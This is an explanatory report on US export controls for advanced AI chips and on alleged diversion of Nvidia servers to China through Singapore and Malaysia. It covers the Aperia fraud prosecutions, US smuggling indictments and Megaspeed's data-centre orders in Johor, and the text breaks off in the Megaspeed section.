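# Singapore and Malaysia as alleged transshipment hubs for controlled AI chips

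## The US export rules and what the trade figures show

Since early 2025, US officials and lawmakers have suspected companies in Singapore and Malaysia of passing American AI chips on to China in breach of US export rules. An AI chip is a processor, usually a graphics processing unit (GPU) from the US company Nvidia, that trains and runs AI models. Buyers normally get it inside a server, a data-centre computer that holds several chips, often eight. Controlled chips are those powerful enough to need a US government licence for export to China. Singapore has charged five people and six companies over servers said to contain Nvidia chips, and US prosecutors have also brought smuggling cases. Most of the accused have yet to stand trial.

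Suspicion of transshipment grew more from sales totals than from any one shipment. When the Chinese company DeepSeek released an AI model that rivalled American ones, Nvidia was billing nearly a fifth of its revenue to Singapore, a city-state of about six million people. How far these totals support the suspicion depends on what the export rules forbid, which has changed several times.

### What the rules require

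The controls date from October 2022, when the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the part of the US Commerce Department that runs export controls, began to require a licence for advanced AI chips going anywhere in China. A data-centre chip needs a licence if it passes certain performance thresholds. Chipmakers could design chips to fall just short of some of the early thresholds. A second package of rules in October 2023 kept the China-wide requirement and closed loopholes in it, according to Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg's *More products and countries added to export restrictions on advanced chips* (2023).

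US rules can still apply to re-exports, which are goods sent on from the country that first received them. *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (Avellar and Grunewald, 2026) explains that foreign firms and individuals who resell AI chips are therefore liable too. BIS can fine a foreign reseller on its own authority, but a criminal case requires an indictment and then extradition. A company with its headquarters or ultimate parent in China needs a licence wherever it takes delivery, so a Chinese firm's subsidiary in Malaysia is in much the same position as its parent in China.

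Until January 2026, the US Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) presumed that it would refuse applications to export controlled AI chips to China. Under its *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026), it now reviews applications for Nvidia's H200, and for chips of similar or lower power, case by case. The policy limits a chip's memory bandwidth and sets a ceiling of 21,000 on its "total processing performance", which is its peak speed multiplied by the length in bits of the numbers it works on. An independent US laboratory must test samples from each shipment, the Chinese customer must screen out unauthorised remote users, and total shipments of a product to China and Macau may not exceed half of what US customers have received. Applications for chips above these limits still face a presumption of denial.

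The new channel also covers only chips shipped from the United States. Re-exports from third countries still face a presumption of denial, even for the H200. A Chinese company might therefore get a licence for an H200 shipped from California, but almost certainly not for one re-exported from Singapore.

Licensed trade has been erratic. Records released by a US House of Representatives committee show approvals for more than 879,000 Nvidia and AMD chips between December 2025 and May 2026, but the entries are marked "Approved, not shipped", according to EconoTimes' *U.S. Records Show Approvals for More Than 879,000 AI Chips for China* (2026). Nvidia later sold China $2.4 billion of licensed products from its Hopper generation, which includes the H200, in the quarter that ended on 25 October 2026. In November its interim chief executive, Colette Kress, announced that these shipments had stopped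 but gave no reason, according to AsiaOne's *Nvidia stops shipping US-approved AI chips to China* (2026). Beijing has been restricting H200 imports to reduce its dependence on US technology, and Reuters reported that about 600,000 of the chips were in Hong Kong awaiting Beijing's approval.

The latest change to the US export rules is the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) rule *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026). Since 19 November 2026, it has required exporters to get a licence to send controlled chips to Singapore, Malaysia, Indonesia, Thailand or Brazil. BIS listed the five countries because they present "a higher-than-normal risk of diversion". Companies with a US headquarters or parent are exempt if the exporter reports the transaction.

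Before that date, and so for nearly all of the period in dispute, a Singapore or Malaysian buyer with no Chinese parent and no known plan to send the chips to China could in practice receive them without a US licence. An earlier scheme, the AI Diffusion Rule of January 2025, would have imposed licensing worldwide, but BIS announced in May 2025 that it would not enforce it, and the November rule formally rescinded it.

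### Transshipment, diversion and remote use

Press accounts often confuse transshipment with diversion, although the law treats them differently. Transshipment is moving goods through one country on the way to another. It is lawful in itself and routine at large ports. Diversion is sending controlled goods to a user or country for which they were not authorised, and US rules forbid it. Diversion can also happen within one country. For example, a Malaysian company diverts controlled servers if it transfers them without a licence to a Chinese-owned firm in Malaysia.

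Remote use means renting computing power from chips in another country, so only data crosses the border. For most of the period, US rules did not stop Chinese companies from doing this. BIS concluded in a 2009 advisory opinion that providing computing capacity through the cloud fell outside its regulations, and it reaffirmed this in 2014, according to the law firm Wiley's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026). A Chinese developer could therefore train a model in a Malaysian data centre on chips it could not lawfully have imported.

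The November 2026 rule narrows that freedom. An exporter now needs a licence if it knows that the chips will go into a data centre providing Chinese-headquartered companies with more than 12 million points of total processing performance. At the H200-class ceiling of 21,000 points a chip, that is about 570 chips, or 71 eight-chip servers, which is small for a data centre. Linked sites are counted together, so an operator cannot avoid the requirement by splitting a cluster. Commercial recommender systems, such as those of online shops and social media companies, are exempt. Data centres that already supply more than the threshold have 90 days to obtain a licence.

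BIS says the change brings remote access into line with the existing controls on physical shipment. Another law firm, Morrison Foerster, warns in *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) that the rule also makes "significant but contestable assertions" about the legal status of earlier data centres that served Chinese customers. The legality of some of those rentals may still be disputed. Even so, evidence that a Chinese company used chips in Malaysia in 2025 is not by itself evidence of smuggling.

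### How a server gets from a US supplier to Malaysia

Nvidia sells some chips directly to the companies that will run them, some to server builders such as Super Micro, Dell or Lenovo, and some through distributors. According to Avellar and Grunewald, only a few large distributors matter, and they rarely sell to the final customer. They sell to resellers, which are many small firms scattered around the world.

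A typical sale might begin when a company in Singapore orders servers from a builder or reseller. The supplier asks who the end user, the party that will run the machines, will be, and the buyer names one, perhaps itself or an affiliate. The supplier checks the name against US lists of restricted parties, takes payment and ships. The servers may land in Singapore and then cross to Malaysia under a new invoice, or go straight to a Malaysian address while the paperwork stays in Singapore. All of this is regular if the named end user is real and ends up with the servers. The supplier has no part in any further sale and may never hear of it.

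This is why the buyer's statement matters so much. Under US law, Nvidia and the server builders are not responsible for what a reseller does later unless they had "knowledge" that it meant to divert the goods. Warning signs in a transaction create a duty to inquire, and a company may not deliberately keep itself ignorant. But the supplier's main evidence about the end user comes from the buyer, and Avellar and Grunewald rate checks on export documents as low in effectiveness because people can forge papers and hide ownership behind layers of companies. Ansari (2026), in *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, argues that the controls as a whole assume somebody can verify end users after the sale and detect diversion through third countries, but provide no means of doing either.

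In early 2025, local law did little to fill the gap. Singapore does not enforce export controls that another country has adopted on its own rather than through an international agreement. It does enforce its own law against fraud, so the Singapore prosecutions concern false representation, in this case an alleged lie to a supplier about who would use the servers. Malaysia required permits for listed strategic goods to leave the country, but the list did not cover these chips, and the government introduced a permit requirement for them only later in 2025. A company could therefore truck a server containing controlled chips from Singapore into Malaysia, and fly it out again, without breaching either country's export controls, though it could still be breaking US law.

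### Nvidia's Singapore revenue

The figure that drew most attention was the revenue that Nvidia's accounts attributed to Singapore. In *Singapore charges three with fraud in cases reportedly linked to smuggling*, Lim (2025) reported for Fortune that this revenue rose tenfold, from $2.3 billion in the fiscal year that ended in January 2023 to $23.7 billion in the year that ended in January 2025, faster than for any other location. Nvidia's total revenue grew nearly fivefold over those two years, from $27.0 billion to $130.5 billion, so Singapore's share roughly doubled, from 8.5% to 18%.

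If the $23.7 billion measured deliveries to Singapore, it would be hard to explain, because the country does not have the data centres to absorb so much equipment. The growth also came just as the controls on China were tightening, which would raise the question of where the chips went next.

Nvidia's $23.7 billion in Singapore revenue is based on where customers book their invoices, and the company says products invoiced there almost always ship elsewhere. A multinational can run its purchasing through a Singapore office and have the servers delivered to a data centre on another continent. Nvidia put shipments to Singapore at only 2% of the year's $130.5 billion revenue, or about $2.6 billion. So at least $21 billion of the $23.7 billion, roughly 90%, was for goods that did not go to Singapore.

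Tan See Leng, then Singapore's second minister for trade and industry, gave a lower figure, telling parliament on 18 February 2025 that products physically delivered to Singapore made up less than 1% of Nvidia's overall revenue. He said the rest of what Nvidia billed there involved no physical shipment into the country. AsiaOne's *Nvidia chips fraud* (2026) also reports his statement that the delivered chips went mainly to large enterprises and the government. Tan spoke before Nvidia had published its full-year results, and the gap between 1% and 2% may come from different periods or ways of counting. Either way, Nvidia's large revenue figure for Singapore measures invoices rather than deliveries.

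The correction removes the most alarming reading of the accounts, but it does not rule out smuggling through Singapore. One per cent of Nvidia's revenue that year was still $1.3 billion, enough to include a large smuggling operation, and servers delivered to Singapore can later be re-exported. The published accounts do not show where the other $21 billion billed to Singapore was delivered. Most of it may well have gone to ordinary data centres in permitted countries, but the billing figure would be the same if some had not.

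Nvidia's Singapore revenue can also leave out chips that are sold to Singapore companies. When a server builder buys chips from Nvidia and sells them to a Singapore company inside its own machines, Nvidia's customer is the builder. Nvidia records the sale under the place where it invoices the builder, which might be the United States or Taiwan, and the later sale to Singapore appears only in the builder's accounts. The fraud charges in Singapore concern servers bought from suppliers of this kind, so the transactions at issue may lie largely outside the revenue figure that prompted the concern, and a fall in that figure would not necessarily mean the trade had declined.

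### The DeepSeek allegation

DeepSeek's release of a free AI tool in January 2025 took around $1 trillion off the value of US technology stocks. It also turned a puzzle about accounts into the political question of how a Chinese company had produced a model as good as the American ones if the export controls worked. US officials were reportedly investigating whether DeepSeek had bought advanced Nvidia chips through third parties in Singapore, and US lawmakers named Singapore in a letter to the White House that month. When Singapore charged three men with fraud in February, the local broadcaster CNA linked the case to the inquiries about DeepSeek, though Lim notes that CNA did not disclose how it knew.

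DeepSeek and its parent, the hedge fund High-Flyer, have instead said in interviews and research papers that they acquired their Nvidia A100 and H800 processors before Washington cut off access to each. That is plausible, since both chips were once sold lawfully in China, but it leaves open whether DeepSeek had other chips. Singapore's officials replied that they do not condone businesses using the city to get around other countries' export controls. The home affairs minister, K. Shanmugam, said in March 2025 that an anonymous tip-off, not a request from a foreign state, had prompted the police investigation.

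The allegation remains unproven. DeepSeek was not among the companies Singapore had charged by mid-November 2026. Those charges depend on what buyers told suppliers, so prosecutors can win by showing that the named end user was false, without identifying the real one.

### Estimates of total smuggling

A different approach is to estimate how many controlled chips have reached China by any route. The best-known attempt is a 2025 study by Erich Grunewald and Tim Fist for the Center for a New American Security, a think tank in Washington. It estimated that between 10,000 and several hundred thousand chips were smuggled in 2024, with a middle estimate of 140,000. Because smuggling leaves no official record, the estimate relies on indirect evidence, including press reports. It suggests that smuggling was probably substantial, but the range is too wide to show whether it was rising or falling.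 Jensen Huang, Nvidia's chief executive at the time, said in May 2025 that there was no evidence of any diversion of AI chips, a position that became harder to defend as prosecutors brought cases.

Even an exact total would not show how the chips had travelled. *Whack-a-Chip* (Gupta, Walker and Reddie, 2024) looked for evidence of restricted chips in the papers and published code of the Chinese technology company Tencent. Tencent's researchers had reported using A100s for one model, and a related team described experiments on eight H100s. Where the papers did not name the chip, the code gave hints. Certain number formats and networking settings work only on Nvidia's data-centre chips from about 2020 onwards, which narrows the possibilities to a few models. This method can help identify the type of chip, but not who sold it.

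Gupta and colleagues list several ways a Chinese company could have obtained such chips. It could have stockpiled them before a ban took effect, as many did with the A100. It could have bought them from underground sellers in China, or through a subsidiary or front company abroad. It could also have rented them. The Financial Times found that iFlytek and SenseTime, two Chinese AI companies under US sanctions, had used A100s through a cloud provider. Only some of these routes broke US rules, and only some could have involved Singapore or Malaysia. A chip obtained illegally from abroad could equally have passed through Taiwan or the Gulf, and a researcher could not tell which from the finished model.

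Licensed sales have since made the presence of these chips in China even weaker evidence of smuggling. Reuters reported that several large Chinese internet companies had each obtained about 10,000 H200s by November 2026, at a time when Washington was approving such purchases. An investigator who finds H200s in a Chinese data centre now needs the serial numbers and invoices to rule out a lawful sale before asking whether the chips were diverted through Singapore.

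## Court cases in Singapore and the United States

Criminal cases can tie suspicions to individual shipments in a way that trade totals cannot, because prosecutors have to identify particular people, sales and dates. Singapore has brought one large case, over what buyers told their server suppliers. US prosecutors have brought several cases over goods that allegedly went to China.

### The Singapore case from the raids to July 2026

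The Singapore investigation began with an anonymous tip-off. On 26 February 2025, police and customs officers raided 22 locations, arrested nine people and seized paper and electronic records. According to the Singapore Police Force's *Three Men To Be Charged For Fraud By False Representation* (2025), the police suspected 22 individuals and companies of fraud by false representation. Prosecutors charged three men on 27 February. Alan Wei Zhaolun and Aaron Woon Guo Jie, the chief executive and head of sales of the Singapore company Aperia International, faced a charge of conspiring to defraud a supplier. Li Ming, a Chinese national, faced a separate fraud charge. Singapore Customs was also checking for offences under customs and import-export laws.

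K. Shanmugam, the minister for home affairs and law, explained the case to reporters on 3 March. According to the Ministry of Home Affairs' *Transcript of Media Conference With Mr K Shanmugam, Minister for Home Affairs* (2025), he said that Dell and Super Micro had supplied the servers to companies based in Singapore, and that the servers had then gone to Malaysia. He did not know whether Malaysia was the final destination and had asked the US and Malaysian governments for information. When a reporter asked whether any chips had reached China, and DeepSeek in particular, he replied that there was some basis for assuming the servers had gone on from Malaysia, but that he did not want to speculate. He would say only that the servers "may" contain Nvidia chips.

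Shanmugam's description of the suspected lie differs from the charges. He spoke of inaccurate declarations about the servers' ultimate destination, made to Singapore's agencies on customs-related documents, while the charges concern statements to suppliers. He warned that the information was preliminary and that the charges might change, but none of the charges police described in July 2026 was a customs offence.

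On 6 March 2025, prosecutors charged Wei and Woon each with a second offence, conspiring to defraud Super Micro in 2024. They falsely assured the supplier that the goods would go only to the authorised recipient, according to the charge sheets quoted in techpartner.news' *Singapore charges men with defrauding Dell, Super Micro*. A week later, prosecutors valued the three men's alleged offences at more than US$390 million, according to Chambers' *Singapore Fraud Prosecution Linked to Export Of Servers Allegedly Involving Nvidia Chips*.

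The next charge came more than a year later, on 2 April 2026, when prosecutors accused Jenny Lim, Aperia International's chief financial officer, of joining the conspiracy against Dell. The three allegedly lied that Aperia International was the end user, according to the Singapore Police Force's *Fourth Individual Charged In Relation To The Case Involving Fraud* (2026).

In July, prosecutors brought additional charges against four people and charged companies for the first time: Aperia International, its sister companies A-Speed Infotech and Aperia Cloud Services (II), and Li's company, Luxuriate Your Life. The Singapore Police Force's *Four Individuals Face Additional Charges And Four Companies Face Charges For Offences* (2026) alleges that Wei, Woon and Lim misled three suppliers, Dell, Super Micro and Asus, between November 2023 and February 2025 by telling them that one of the companies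 in the Aperia group would be the end user.

Li allegedly lied to Super Micro in two exchanges in November 2023, saying that his company would keep the machines and rent them out, and that he was its employee. Police say he controlled the company. He also faces one charge each of fraudulent trading, abetting unauthorised access to another company's bank account, and abetting a director's neglect of duty at another company.

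In July, prosecutors charged the Aperia executives with money laundering. They accuse Wei of putting about S$38 million of criminal benefits into a house valued at about S$55 million. Police have barred the sale or transfer of the house and seized about S$1 million from bank accounts. Wei also allegedly received about S$3.2 million of criminal benefits in his personal accounts, and Lim and Woon allegedly received about S$1 million each.

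Wei pleaded not guilty on 6 July, and his lawyer called the charges "misconceived", Gao reported for Bloomberg in *Singapore files new charges in Nvidia chip fraud case*. Aperia denied wrongdoing on behalf of its companies and said that they and Wei were cooperating with the authorities. Woon, Lim and Li had not indicated how they would plead. Prosecutors allege that the three server suppliers, Dell, Super Micro and Asus, are the victims, and have not accused them or Nvidia of anything in this case.

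The defence has so far only hinted at its argument. *Nvidia chips case* (Alkhatib, 2026) reports that lawyers for Wei and the Aperia companies said they would contest every charge, and that the deals required compliance with the rules of several jurisdictions. They also asked the authorities to take "regulatory flux" into account. They may therefore argue that the accused misunderstood what they had to declare. This could matter because the prosecution alleges dishonesty, and a genuine mistake about who counts as an end user is not dishonest. Wei and the three companies had pre-trial conferences set for 14 August 2026.

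### The November charges and the 917 servers

On 13 November 2026 prosecutors charged a fifth person, Shi Bingzhe, and two more companies, Superphi and NJ Global Financial. Shi was a director of Superphi and chief operating officer of NJ Global. Police allege that the two companies acquired 917 servers from Aperia International in 41 transactions between May 2024 and February 2025. Superphi faces six counts and NJ Global 35. Shi faces 41, for allegedly consenting to each offence as a key officer of the companies.

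News reports disagree about what the offence is. AsiaOne calls it money laundering in one sentence and consenting to fraud in the next. CNA's *Fifth person charged in Singapore over alleged fraud conspiracy* (2026) refers to fraud in its headline and money laundering in its summary. Tan's early Straits Times report, *Man handed 41 charges in relation to Nvidia chips case* (2026), mentions a single charge of acquiring criminal benefits among the 41, and dates the hearing a day early. The Singapore Police Force's statement, *Fifth Individual and Two Additional Companies Charged In Relation To The Case* (2026), may have caused some of the confusion, because its full title includes the name of the whole case, "fraud by false representation on suppliers of servers".

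The new charges are for money laundering. EconoTimes' *Singapore Charges Shi Bingzhe and Two Firms in 917-Server Case* (2026), which paraphrases the police statement most fully, reports that the charges fall under Singapore's 1992 law on confiscating the benefits of crime. The penalties confirm this, as Shi could face up to ten years in prison on each count, the maximum police gave in July for money laundering. Fraud by false representation carries up to 20 years.

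Prosecutors allege that the two companies took the servers with reasonable grounds to believe that Aperia International had obtained them by fraud. Prosecutors do not accuse Shi of lying to Dell, Super Micro or Asus. The November charges depend on the earlier ones because the servers were the benefits of fraud only if Aperia International committed fraud.

They also identify who received the servers after Aperia, which the earlier charges did not. If Aperia International passed 917 servers to two other companies, it is hard to see how it could have been the servers' end user, wherever they went afterwards. Shi and the two companies are due back in court on 4 January 2027.

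The charges as now reported are:

| Accused | Role at the time | Charges |
|---|---|---|
| Alan Wei Zhaolun | Chief executive, Aperia group | 8 fraud, 3 money laundering |
| Jenny Lim | Chief financial officer, Aperia group | 8 fraud, 1 money laundering |
| Aaron Woon Guo Jie | Head of sales, Aperia group | 8 fraud, 1 money laundering |
| Li Ming | Controller of Luxuriate Your Life | 2 fraud, 3 other |
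| Shi Bingzhe | Officer of Superphi and NJ Global | 41 money laundering |
| Aperia International | Buyer of servers | 5 fraud |
| Aperia Cloud Services (II) | Buyer of servers | 2 fraud |
| A-Speed Infotech | Buyer of servers | 1 fraud |
| Luxuriate Your Life | Intended buyer of servers | 2 fraud |
| Superphi | Acquired servers from Aperia International | 6 money laundering |
| NJ Global Financial | Acquired servers from Aperia International | 35 money laundering |

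The number of chips involved depends on the type of server. Assuming eight chips in each, 917 servers would hold 7,336 chips, about a twentieth of Grunewald and Fist's middle estimate of 140,000 chips smuggled to China in 2024. The comparison gives only a sense of scale, since the charges as reported do not allege that these servers went to China.

### Why the charge is fraud, and what a conviction would prove

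Singapore does not enforce US export controls, so sending servers to Malaysia in breach of them was not in itself a crime under Singapore law. Deceiving a supplier is a crime, regardless of the goods involved. At the press conference, Shanmugam defined fraud as making false statements to induce someone to act as they otherwise would not have. A supplier given a false answer about the end user may ship goods that it would have withheld because of US rules. US export controls thus provide the motive for the alleged lie, although the Singapore court does not have to apply them.

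To convict on the main fraud charges, the court would have to find that the accused told a supplier that an Aperia company would be the end user, that this was untrue, and that they acted dishonestly. Invoices showing that Aperia International had already agreed to sell the servers to somebody else might be enough, even if the real end user remained unknown.

A conviction would therefore leave most of the smuggling question open, including what the servers contained. The police statements of February 2025, April 2026 and July 2026 describe the goods only as servers and do not mention Nvidia or AI chips. Chua (2026) reports in *Nvidia chips case* that the authorities thought the servers most likely contained items subject to US export controls, which is stronger than Shanmugam's "may" but still an assessment.

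A verdict on the fraud charge would leave a larger gap, because it would not establish the servers' final destination. If Aperia International lied about being the end user, the charge could succeed whether the servers stayed in a Malaysian data centre with no Chinese owner or went on to Shanghai, and the proof needed would be the same. An acquittal would be no more informative, because the prosecution might fail to prove dishonesty even if the servers were running in China.

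Prosecutors may produce shipping papers and payment records at trial to show that the end-user statements were false. These could also reveal where at least some of the servers went next, which a verdict does not require. Shanmugam told reporters that Singapore had no visibility beyond its borders, so records of any onward shipment would have to come from Malaysia or the companies.

### US prosecutions that allege routes through the region

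US prosecutors can bring charges for the export itself. By December 2026, they had brought at least five federal cases over attempts to move Nvidia equipment to China, several involving transit points in Southeast Asia, according to EconoTimes' *Five U.S. Cases Trace Alleged Routes for Nvidia Equipment to China* (2026).

In an early case from Los Angeles, the Justice Department announced in August 2025 that Chuan Geng and Shiwei Yang, who ran a small California company, ALX Solutions, had been arrested on a criminal complaint. It accused them of exporting tens of millions of dollars' worth of AI chips to China without licences between October 2022 and July 2025. ALX's shipments were listed as going to freight forwarders in Singapore and Malaysia, but companies in Hong Kong and mainland China paid ALX, which suggests that the forwarders were not the real customers. A criminal complaint requires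 only probable cause, far less than a conviction does.

In the larger Earthmade Computer case, federal agents arrested Greg Lui, the owner of Earthmade, a technology company near Los Angeles, on 1 October 2026. The US Department of Justice's *California Man Arrested for Smuggling More Than $300 Million in Export-Controlled Computer* (2026) announced a three-count indictment over servers containing US-made GPUs. Prosecutors allege that in 2023 and 2024 Lui and others bought restricted servers through Earthmade, routed them through Malaysia and Singapore, and re-exported them to China without licences. Lui and the others allegedly used false documents that named permitted end users and destinations.

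According to the indictment, Earthmade also received more than $176 million from two shipping companies based in Malaysia between January and October 2024 (Kovar, *Feds Arrest Solution Provider Owner In Alleged $300M GPU Server Smuggling Scheme*, 2026). Shipping companies do not usually buy AI servers on that scale for their own use, so the payments suggest that somebody else was the customer, but they do not show who. Lui is charged with conspiring to violate export controls, outbound smuggling and conspiring to launder money. His arraignment, the hearing at which a defendant normally enters a plea, was due on 2 October, according to IANS's *US man charged in $300 million China tech case* (2026).

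One of Lui's alleged orders was for 27 restricted servers at about $7.6 million, or some $281,000 each. At roughly that price, $300 million would buy about 1,070 servers, so the Earthmade case may be similar in size to the 917-server case in Singapore. The price also gives some reason to doubt the estimate of 7,336 chips, or eight per server, in the Singapore case. Boult (2026), in *Singapore Executive Faces Money Laundering Charges in Nvidia-Linked Case*, values the 917 servers at more than US$100 million. If the true figure is close to $100 million, each server cost only about $109,000, which would suggest fewer or cheaper chips than in Lui's order. If it is well above that, eight advanced chips per server remains plausible.

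The case involving the largest sums is against Yih-Shyan "Wally" Liaw, a co-founder of Super Micro. In March 2026, federal prosecutors in New York charged Liaw and two others with conspiring to divert the company's servers to China. They allege that an unnamed company in Southeast Asia bought about $2.5 billion worth of servers in 2024 and 2025, and that at least $510 million worth went to China within a few weeks in the spring of 2025. The defendants allegedly deceived Super Micro's compliance staff and US officials about where the servers were. Prosecutors did not charge Super Micro, which said the alleged conduct broke its policies.

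This case may have little to do with Singapore or Malaysia. Gao reports that the US suspects a company involved in Thailand's national AI programme of helping to smuggle Super Micro machines worth billions of dollars to Chinese customers, including Alibaba. If that company is the unnamed buyer, the indictment is evidence of diversion through Southeast Asia, but not through either country.

### What the two sets of charges establish about destination

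The US charges go further than the Singapore ones by alleging an unlicensed export to China. To convict Lui of conspiring to violate the controls, prosecutors would have to connect the plan to a destination that needed a licence. Because conspiracy is an agreement, a jury could convict without finding that each server arrived in China or identifying the Chinese company that used the chips.

Singapore and Malaysia also have different roles in the two sets of cases. Geng, Yang and Lui allegedly bought or exported the goods from California and sent them through the two countries to China. In the Aperia case, the alleged deception took place in Singapore, where Dell's local branch was one of the suppliers. The US cases therefore contain the stronger allegation that chips passed through the region to China, and the Singapore case the stronger allegation that companies based there helped obtain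 servers under false pretences. Linking these allegations would require evidence of where the Aperia servers went after Malaysia, which Singapore was already seeking in March 2025.

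## Johor's data centres and the Megaspeed investigation

In recent years, developers have built many data centres in Johor, the Malaysian state across a narrow strait from Singapore. Servers shipped there from Singapore therefore have an obvious and lawful place to stay, but outsiders cannot easily tell whether they do. Investigators and reporters have most closely examined the case of Megaspeed International, a Singapore cloud company whose Malaysian subsidiary, Speedmatrix, ordered billions of dollars' worth of Nvidia equipment.

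### Why Johor filled up

Singapore stopped approving new data centres in 2019 because they use so much electricity and land. It lifted the pause in 2022 but has rationed new capacity since. Johor had cheap land and spare power and was close enough to Singapore for fast links to the city's networks and customers, so developers built there instead.

Malaysia as a whole had 55 operating data centres in November 2026, out of 117 approved projects, according to *Malaysia to warn data centres over US-blacklisted firms* (Tan, 2026). More than half of the approved projects had yet to open, so the country will probably keep importing servers for years.

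In May 2025, Speedmatrix agreed to lease 96 megawatts of data-centre capacity from YTL, a Malaysian conglomerate, for $897 million over seven years, according to internal records described in The Straits Times' *Megaspeed’s US$13b in AI computing deals* (2026). It also considered a 100-megawatt site from Computility Technology and had smaller leases with Bridge Data Centres, Brightray Science and the Chinese operator GDS.

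### Two explanations for the same imports

Malaysia's imports of AI servers would rise whether all the machines went into local data centres or some were only passing through. Import totals therefore cannot distinguish the two cases, and customs categories also group AI servers with other computers. There are no import permits to check either, because Malaysia does not require them for AI chips, as its Ministry of Investment, Trade and Industry (MITI) confirmed in AsiaOne's *MITI says it never cleared Megaspeed, Speedmatrix* (2026).

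Inspectors could get better evidence by entering the buildings and matching the serial numbers on the racks with the suppliers' invoices. Electricity bills would also help, since a hall full of AI servers draws far more power than an empty one.

Chinese companies can rent computing power in Johor and use it remotely, which was generally lawful for most of the period. They pay a Southeast Asian company large sums for access to Nvidia hardware, and buying smuggled servers through an intermediary might leave a similar trail of payments. Money from China therefore does not show which of the two took place. Megaspeed's dealings with the Chinese technology company Alibaba are an example.

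### What Megaspeed ordered

Alice Huang, who is not related to Nvidia's Jensen Huang, founded Megaspeed in 2023. Nvidia approved the company as a partner within four days, and it became Nvidia's largest customer in Southeast Asia, according to Bloomberg's *Nvidia’s Blackwell tech used at China site tied to Alice Huang* (2026).

Reuters obtained records of 110 internal contract approvals from 2024 and 2025, worth a combined $13.3 billion. That total is higher than what Megaspeed spent on chips because it includes deposits, loans, amendments and overlapping transactions. The hardware orders are a better guide to its chip purchases. Speedmatrix placed some of its largest orders with Aivres Systems, a Californian server maker with ownership ties to Inspur, a Chinese company that the US government blacklisted in 2023. The chip counts below assume that each H100 or H200 server holds eight chips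 and that each GB300 unit is a full rack of 72 chips from Nvidia's newer Blackwell generation, which is consistent with the price.

| Speedmatrix order | Value | Units | Value per unit | Chips (estimate) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GB300 units, July 2025 | $804 million | 249 | $3.2 million | 17,900 |
| H100 servers | $578 million | 2,362 | $245,000 | 18,900 |
| H200 servers | $547 million | 2,248 | $243,000 | 18,000 |
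| H100 servers | $265 million | 1,088 | $244,000 | 8,700 |
| H200 servers | about $199 million | 818 | $243,000 | 6,500 |

These orders total about 70,000 chips, half of Grunewald and Fist's middle estimate of the number of chips smuggled to China in 2024. But Reuters could not establish which orders the suppliers fulfilled, who used all the equipment, or whether anyone obtained the US licences that some of the deals may have needed.

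In one smaller, odd purchase, Megaspeed's Singapore entity signed a $42 million supplement for 166 units of the H800, a chip that Nvidia had slowed down specifically for the Chinese market. The US rules of October 2023 then barred its sale there without a licence. The seller may have been clearing stock it could no longer send to China, but a buyer with customers in China would also have had reason to want the chips.

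### The contracts with Alibaba

Alibaba dealt with Megaspeed through a Singapore subsidiary, Apex Enterprise Solutions. Two entries from March 2025 record refundable deposits of $2.12 billion for 615 computing modules and $1.52 billion for 440 Blackwell systems. Both amended an agreement to supply computing power until March 2028, so on paper Alibaba was renting computing power rather than buying machines.

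Some of the figures closely match Speedmatrix's hardware orders. Apex had a $445 million agreement covering 2,248 modules, the same number as in one of the H200 orders. Another agreement, worth $1.1 billion, added 44,820 petaflops of capacity (a petaflop is a million billion calculations per second), due by 28 February 2026. That is exactly 180 petaflops for each of the 249 GB300 units, the speed of a 72-chip Blackwell rack in 16-bit arithmetic. Speedmatrix seems to have ordered these machines to fill particular Alibaba contracts.

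The deposits are also large for a rental. At about $3.4 million per system, they are slightly more than Speedmatrix was paying for each GB300 unit before extra components, so Alibaba was in effect paying for the hardware in advance. Culper Research, a US short-seller, had alleged something similar in May 2026, suggesting that Alibaba may have channelled billions of dollars through Apex to finance Megaspeed's chip purchases. Culper stood to gain if Nvidia's shares fell, but corporate records confirm a financial link. *Alibaba-Megaspeed financing link traced via Singapore, Malaysia units amid Nvidia chip scrutiny* (Cheong and Liang, 2026) reports that Speedmatrix pledged equipment to Apex in June 2024 as security for its contractual obligations, and that the pledge was still active on 11 November 2026.

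This raises the question of whose servers they were, though it is not evidence that any went to China. Under US rules introduced in 2023, a supplier could not freely ship controlled chips that an overseas company was acquiring on a Chinese firm's behalf, according to AsiaOne's *Megaspeed records reveal $16.7b in Nvidia deals with Alibaba unit, Inspur-linked supplier* (2026). Megaspeed could argue that it owned the machines and sold only a service, for which the customer paid early. US investigators could counter that a customer who funds the hardware and holds a claim over it is close to being the buyer. If Apex enforced such a claim and took controlled servers, the transfer would need a US licence even if the servers never left Johor, because Apex's parent is Chinese.

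Alibaba said that Apex had never diverted chips in violation of US restrictions.

### Where the chips were

The New York Times reported in November 2026 that Speedmatrix operated Nvidia chips for Alibaba at a YTL data centre in Johor. If so, at least some of the chips stayed in Malaysia and Alibaba used them remotely. YTL Power, YTL's utility company, denied helping China obtain Nvidia chips and said it complied with Malaysian law and US trade controls, according to SoyaCincau's *YTL Power denies helping China obtain Nvidia GPUs* (2026).

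Speedmatrix had also contracted for enough power to run what it ordered. An eight-chip H100 or H200 server draws roughly 10 kilowatts at full load and a GB300 rack about 140, so the orders in the table would need around 100 megawatts. The YTL agreement would supply 96, and Speedmatrix rented another 18 from the operator DayOne, according to *DayOne Cuts Ties With Megaspeed's Malaysian Unit as Nvidia Chip Fallout Widens* (Faisal, 2026). These contracts make local use plausible, because a company planning to send most of its servers to China would have little reason to pay for this much space. But they show only what Speedmatrix planned. The YTL space may not have been ready when the earlier servers arrived, and a company could fill most of a data centre and still ship some servers elsewhere.

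Bloomberg found that two Chinese companies had installed Blackwell chips in a Shanghai data centre linked to Alice Huang. The United States has not approved the most powerful Blackwell chips for export to China, so their presence there would suggest that someone broke US export controls. The link to Huang makes Megaspeed a natural suspect, but Chinese companies can get chips from several sources. Connecting the Shanghai machines to a Speedmatrix order would require serial numbers or shipping papers.

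### The US investigation and the check of June 2025

The US Commerce Department opened an investigation into Megaspeed in 2024, after detecting suspicious activity while monitoring for chip diversion. In May 2025, the department asked Nvidia for records of direct and indirect sales to Megaspeed. Nvidia put the company on its "no sell" list the next month, according to the US Department of Justice's *JOINT STATEMENT FROM DEPARTMENT OF COMMERCE AND DEPARTMENT OF JUSTICE* (2026).

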